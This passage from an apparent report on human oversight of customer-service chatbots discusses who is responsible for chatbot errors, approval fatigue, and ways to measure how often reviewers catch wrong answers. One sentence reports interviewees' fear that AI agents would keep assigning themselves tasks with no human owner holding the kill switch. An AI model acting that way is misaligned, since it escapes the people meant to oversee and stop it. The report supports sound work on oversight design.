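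A wrong answer also differs from a security incident because someone who knows the company's rules has to notice it before anyone can act. An organisation that can halt its AI within ten minutes of a break-in might take three weeks to find a wrong sentence about refunds. The poll is therefore some evidence of whether organisations can stop their AI, but almost no evidence of whether they would know an answer was wrong, which is the knowledge that failed in most of the cases above.

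ISACA also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Board or executives | 28% |
| Chief information officer or chief technology officer | 18% |
| Chief information security officer | 13% |
| Don't know | 20% |

The two answers naming technical officers together account for 31% of respondents, slightly more than the share for the board. No published answer names the head of a business function, such as customer service, although the four published answers leave 21% of respondents unaccounted for. The poll therefore suggests that people in IT and audit don't see business ownership as the norm. Customer-service managers might answer differently. Respondents may also have taken "ultimately responsible" to mean the person who takes the blame for a serious failure, rather than the person who checks the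 chatbot's conversations.

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, found related worries when they interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in companies expanding their use of AI agents. Some feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to use the "kill switch". In a separate survey of 370 executives, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and the survey didn't measure whether the executives' companies already had such safeguards. The interviewees agreed almost unanimously that companies should start by listing their agents and the owner of each. A company with only one or two agents can do this without special software.

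### Control over an answer and control over the service

When companies claim that humans remain in control of a chatbot, they may mean that someone can correct or withhold an answer before the customer sees it, or that someone can restrict or switch off the whole service.

New York fully controlled whether MyCity's chatbot ran: one mayor kept it online and the next closed it. The city had much less control over what the chatbot told a particular employer about tips, because nobody read the answer before the employer saw it. Bankwest's staff have that control, since an employee conducts each chat and can ignore the AI's suggestion.

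Few customer-service chatbots work like Bankwest's, because reading every reply would use up much of the staff time the chatbot saves. In the ISACA poll, 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect. Another 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people intervene only when something alerts them, and 20% didn't know. These answers again cover all kinds of AI. An employee who reads an AI-drafted email before sending it could count as approving an action, so the share for customer-service chatbots is probably well below 36%.

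A company can partly control individual answers without having anyone read them. If the business owner has IT block any reply that promises a refund above £100, she has made a decision about thousands of future answers. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, control can pass through software as long as the software responds to her reasons. Blocking works for amounts and forbidden words, which software can recognise reliably, but it works poorly for a reply that leaves out an exception, because there is no forbidden phrase to find.

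Control over the service can't make up for this. Switching off the chatbot prevents further wrong answers but also stops many right ones, and it doesn't help a customer who has already thrown away the receipt on its advice. Somebody also has to find the error first, so the value of switching it off depends on the people who review the answers.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. It starts from a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests also develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The review is part of an argument for redesigning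 AI agents, contains no new experiment, and draws many examples from programming. But an employee who approves chatbot drafts all day does similarly repetitive work and may also stop checking them closely.

A reviewer's high accuracy rate can hide from managers that she isn't checking the drafts. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who approves every one without reading it makes the right decision 98% of the time. The company should therefore measure how many of the wrong drafts she catches.

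Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed, since operators have also caught automated systems' errors. They mention that it can help to have people form their own view of a case before they see the AI's output. A transcript reviewer could read the customer's question and look up the rule before reading the chatbot's reply. She would review fewer chats, but a fluent wrong answer would be less likely to persuade her.

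Software can also help people review documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking court papers in debt cases where the debtor had not responded. In a sample of 204, reviewers whose assistant supplied citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers working alone, a relative gain of 6%. This implies that accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94% and errors fell by nearly half. Errors fell by 62% on the question of how much the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt. Checking each requirement also took 24% to 34% less time.

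The reviewers in that study were looking for defects in legal papers, not chatbot mistakes, and the results don't show how they would have handled an assistant that cited the wrong passage. The study does support the earlier advice to keep the current policy open beside the transcript. A transcript reviewer who saved as much time as the court reviewers could read 66 to 76 chats in the time she now needs for 50.

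It also matters when a person steps in, and waiting until the customer is angry is a poor choice. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Human intervention worked better when software flagged a technical problem, or when a person started the handover, than when software flagged an upset customer. The researchers explain that in the last case, help arrived only after the customer's mood had worsened. Upset customers may also have harder problems, which would make any help less effective.

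An overseer's powers may also affect how responsible she feels. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These findings concern feelings rather than missed errors, and a drone crash is far more dramatic than a wrong refund rule. Still, they fit the concern about tracing. If a company makes someone responsible for a chatbot she can't influence, she may not come to think of its answers as her own.

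The design of the reviewer's job may matter for the same reason. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers stimulating work and enough autonomy, partly because people who find their work meaningful are more likely to want to do it well. A reviewer has a better job if she can get a topic restricted when she finds a serious error than if her reports go unread.

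None of these studies measured how often a reviewer notices a wrong refund rule in a chatbot transcript, but a company can measure this itself. The business owner could add transcripts with known errors to the review queue, without showing them to customers or telling the reviewer which they are. The owner would need a fair number of them to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, while catching 70 of 100 would narrow that range to 60% to 79%.

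The result would also show how many chats she needs to read. To have the same chance of finding a fault, a reviewer who notices only 40% of wrong answers has to read about two and a half times as many chats as one who notices them all.
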